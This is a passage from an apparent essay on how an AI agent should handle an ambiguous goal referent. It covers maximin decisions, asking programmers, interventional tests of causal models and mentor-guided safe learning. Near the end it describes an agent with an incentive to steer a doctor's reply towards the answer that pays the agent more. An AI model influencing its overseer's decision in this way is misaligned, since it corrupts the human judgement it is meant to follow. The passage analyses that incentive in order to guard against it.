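Finding out usually takes time. If Eva's illness advances while the agent waits, so that every treatment keeps only a fraction of its value, the averaging and maximin rules almost agree on when to wait. The averaging agent should wait for a conclusive answer if the treatments will keep more than 49.3% (37/75) of their value, and the maximin agent should wait if they will keep more than 49.2% (29/59).

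They can disagree sharply when the agent doesn't know what waiting will bring. Economists have studied this in investments that can't be undone. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, describe an investor who can pay 145 for a project now worth 100. In each of the next two periods, the project's value rises or falls by half, and the investor counts a payoff one period away at a fifth of its size. After one rise, the project is worth 150, so investing at once yields 5. Investing after a second rise would yield 80. If the odds of that rise are even, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. An investor who thinks the chance of a rise is either 1/2 or 1/4, and assumes the worse, values waiting at 4 and invests immediately.

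Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, found the opposite effect for a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 40 this year, then 160 next year in a boom or 40 in a slump. If the firm waits, it can choose to build only in a boom, but it gives up this year's profit. With no interest to pay and an even chance of a boom, building now is worth 40 and waiting 30. If the chance could be as low as 1/4, building now is worth 10 in the worst case and waiting 15, so a cautious firm waits.

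The results differ because the investor who commits exchanges an ambiguous future for a known sum, whereas the firm that commits takes on ambiguous profits. *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2011), the published version of the first paper, states the general result that ambiguity can hasten or delay a commitment, depending on how much of it concerns waiting and how much concerns the commitment.

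Half a dose each resembles the investor's known sum, since it is worth 29 on either reading. Suppose waiting lowers the value of the outcome by 10, and the record identifying Eva may never turn up. An averaging agent that gives the record an even chance values waiting at (75 + 37)/2 − 10 = 46, more than the 37 from acting now. A maximin agent that knew the chance was even would also wait, because waiting would guarantee it an expected value of 34, more than the 29 from half doses. But if it knows only that the chance is between 10% and 90%, it values waiting at 0.1 × 59 + 0.9 × 29 − 10 = 22 and gives the half doses now. Maximin therefore favours waiting when acting is the ambiguous choice, but favours acting early when a safe act is available and the benefit of waiting is in doubt.

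### Whom to ask

An agent that wants to make diamonds may find several things in its world model that match its description of diamond. In an account set out on Arbital's page on ontology identification, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that the agent ask its programmers rather than optimise a probabilistic mix of the matches as if it were merely uncertain which one is true. Asking matters most when the matches call for different strategies, as Eva's readings do.

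Asking the programmers is difficult because "programmer" is also a term the agent has to find in its model. If it learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms, and its new physics contains only quantum fields, it may no longer know whom to ask. One remedy is to identify the programmers by their role, as the agents that caused its code to exist. Another is to define a query by the agent's own sense data, such as the input from a particular webcam. But that definition fails when the agent gets a new webcam, and a more general one brings back the original ambiguity.

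Christiano replied, as he did about diamonds, that the agent can reuse whatever method it originally learned the term with. He thought the agent would probably need no separate step, because its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics, and would even help it revise those beliefs. People do something similar, as when a chemist learns about quarks and can still identify her colleagues.

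This is a good answer to the worry that the agent will find no programmers, but it doesn't cover the case where the method returns two candidates. Even then, the regress is a serious problem only if the candidates would answer differently. If "the doctor" could mean either the one who wrote the instruction or the one now on duty, and both say that Eva is x, the agent can act without knowing which one it should have asked.

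### An experiment that separates the models

Sometimes the agent can test which model is right. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent can do this and when it can safely stop. Its simplest example has two models with three yes-or-no variables, which fit the earlier case of violent video games. In both models, neglected children play the games and other children don't. In model 1, the games cause aggression. In model 2, the neglect causes it directly. For a child who is neglected, plays the games and is aggressive, the models predict the following.

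| Change | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | aggressive | aggressive |
| End the neglect | not aggressive | not aggressive |
| Ban the games | not aggressive | aggressive |

Banning the games would show which model is right, because the two models predict different results. Watching more children wouldn't help, because both models predict that the neglected ones will be aggressive and the others won't. Checking that this child is neglected wouldn't help either, since both models imply it.

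Khanzadeh and colleagues turn this into a bound on every method that learns from observation alone. Let R(P, P′) be the share of permitted interventions on which two models P and P′ disagree. If both fit the data, then

worst-case expected error ≥ ½ × the largest R(P, P′)

where the error is the share of interventions that the learner predicts wrongly. The proof is short. The data look the same whichever model is true, so the learner gives the same answer in both cases. An answer close to P must be far from P′, and its two errors must add up to at least R(P, P′), so one of them is at least half of that. In the example, the models disagree on one of the two changes, which makes R equal to 1/2 and the bound 1/4. A learner that picks a model by tossing a coin has exactly that expected error. More data lowers the bound only if it includes situations that had not occurred before, such as a neglected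 child who doesn't play the games. If the world never produces such a child unaided, the bound stays at 1/4 forever.

Their remedy is a loop.

1. List every model that fits the observations.
2. Find an intervention, within a cost limit, on which two of the remaining models disagree. By default, choose the cheapest, where cost measures how far the intervention departs from what the agent observed.
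3. Run it on the real system.
4. Discard every model that predicted the wrong result.
5. Repeat until the remaining models agree on every intervention within the limit.

If the true model was on the list, the loop never discards it, so when the loop stops, every remaining model agrees with it on all the permitted interventions, including those that nobody has run. The agent can tell when to stop without knowing which model is true, because it only checks whether the remaining models agree with one another on those interventions. If the ban leaves the child aggressive, for example, the agent rules out model 1 and the loop stops after one step. The remaining models may still disagree about more drastic interventions.

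An agent that has to choose only one act can often stop sooner, once the same act is best under every surviving model. The full loop is more useful to someone who will rely on the model for many later decisions. It can take a lot of computation, because deciding whether any intervention within the limit separates two models is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Coloured digits

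The study tested these ideas on images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the second digit. Otherwise, it selects the third. The correct label depends on whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, digits of 5 or more are always reddish and lower digits are always greenish, so a network could label all these images correctly from colour alone.

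Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when Khanzadeh and colleagues changed one digit's colour, or swapped it for a digit of the other size, the networks were wrong on 26% of the edited images because they had learned the colours. With the same amount of data, giving one training digit in ten a random colour reduced this error to about 3%, while giving one in a hundred a random colour reduced it only to 13%. Data can settle which interpretation is correct if it includes informative cases, though rare ones take much longer to have an effect.

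The researchers then used the loop to find out what other networks were responding to. They built each network with one internal unit per digit, and the candidate models described how each unit might respond to the digit's shape and colour. A limit on how much colour could change left about 210 permitted edits to each image. The loop tested an average of 13.6 edits before the surviving models agreed to within 0.05 on the network's output. Random testing with the same stopping rule needed about eight times as many. In all 1,728 runs where the true description was among the candidates, the surviving models made correct predictions for every permitted edit.

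The guarantee fails if the true model is not among the candidates. In three networks, the researchers added a second route for reading the pointer digit, so the unit that seemed to encode it had no effect on the answer. In every candidate model, that unit affected the answer. The loop tests only what the candidates disagree about, so it never checked this. When it could set internal units as well as edit images, under the larger of two limits on testing, 97% of runs ended with the surviving candidates in agreement and wrong, and nothing in the loop's results revealed the error.

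Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend a separate round of randomly chosen interventions. Twenty of them exposed 69% of the false guarantees. An agent needs about ln(1/β)/ρ random tests to have a 1 − β probability of catching a set of models that is wrong on a fraction ρ of interventions. For example, it needs about 30 tests for a 95% chance of catching models that are wrong a tenth of the time. An agent that suspects all its models are wrong should also ask some questions for which they all predict the same answer. This applies to Eva's agent too, because the doctor's reply to "is Eva x or y?" will not reveal that she is a third girl.

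### Tests that cannot be undone

An experiment is useful only if the agent can recover from it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. It can find out only by taking one of them, and by then it's too late to use the knowledge. Many results in learning theory avoid this problem by judging an agent only on how well it does after its mistakes. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining options are equally bad.

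In their model, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks only when a situation is too unlike any it has met before. This relies on local generalisation, the assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had used the same assumption for the narrower aim of avoiding disaster. That paper multiplies payoffs across steps, while most theories add them, so later successes cannot make up for a payoff of zero.

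Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's total shortfall from the mentor and the number of times it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. The agent therefore approaches the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Progress may be slow, because the bound on the shortfall grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Halving the average shortfall that the bound allows takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues also compare the agent only with its mentor, whose mistakes it may copy. Kosoy's earlier result, which they discuss, shows that an agent can surpass a mentor who acts safely and sometimes optimally, but only in a world with finitely many states.

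Unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of ambiguity. Eva's ward may look just like others the agent has worked in, so an agent that asks only when a situation is unfamiliar would not ask about her. An agent with an ambiguous model also needs to ask when its interpretations favour different acts, much as some classifiers abstain when their models disagree. But a mentor who answers by acting has one advantage over a programmer who answers questions, because the mentor doesn't have to explain what "Eva" means in the agent's terms. A doctor can settle the choice by giving x the full dose.

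### What no test can settle

An agent can't settle some differences with the interventions available to it, but can settle them easily in another way. Suppose a lamp lights if any of ten visible switches or one hidden switch is on. All ten visible switches are currently on, so the agent has to turn them all off to test the hidden one. If it may touch only nine, no experiment will work, but opening the panel and looking settles the question immediately. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that the difference in effort between experimenting and looking can be arbitrarily large.

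Other differences between models remain after both experiments and inspection. Two models of a patient may predict the same effects for every treatment and differ only on what those treatments would have done if she had been born with different genes. An agent that wants to help this patient can ignore the difference. Complete shuffles of the kind Putnam described are harmless for a similar reason.

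The ambiguity of "Eva" does matter to the choice, and no experiment on the twins will remove it, because the drug has the same visible effects on x whether or not x is Eva. The agent needs evidence about the name, such as a birth record or the doctor's memory. If the doctor never knew that there were two girls, that evidence doesn't exist. The doctor can still decide now which girl to treat, and an agent whose task is to carry out the doctor's wishes can follow that decision as it would an answer.

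If the doctor is reporting a fact, the agent gains nothing by influencing the reply, because being told "x" when Eva is y leads to an outcome worth −17. But if the reply itself decides who counts as Eva, the agent gets 91 when the doctor says "x" and 59 when the doctor says "y", so it has a reason to steer the doctor towards x. Arbital lists a safeguard against this as a research goal, which is that the agent should treat what its goal refers to as a historical fact that its future acts can't change. That works when there is such a fact, but otherwise the doctor has to decide without the agent's influence, for instance before learning which hospital has the stronger drug.

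Alpha, outside the Cabinet, has nobody to ask. If no fact settles whether he is Omega, he couldn't find out by scanning either man, so he should pay nothing for a scan.
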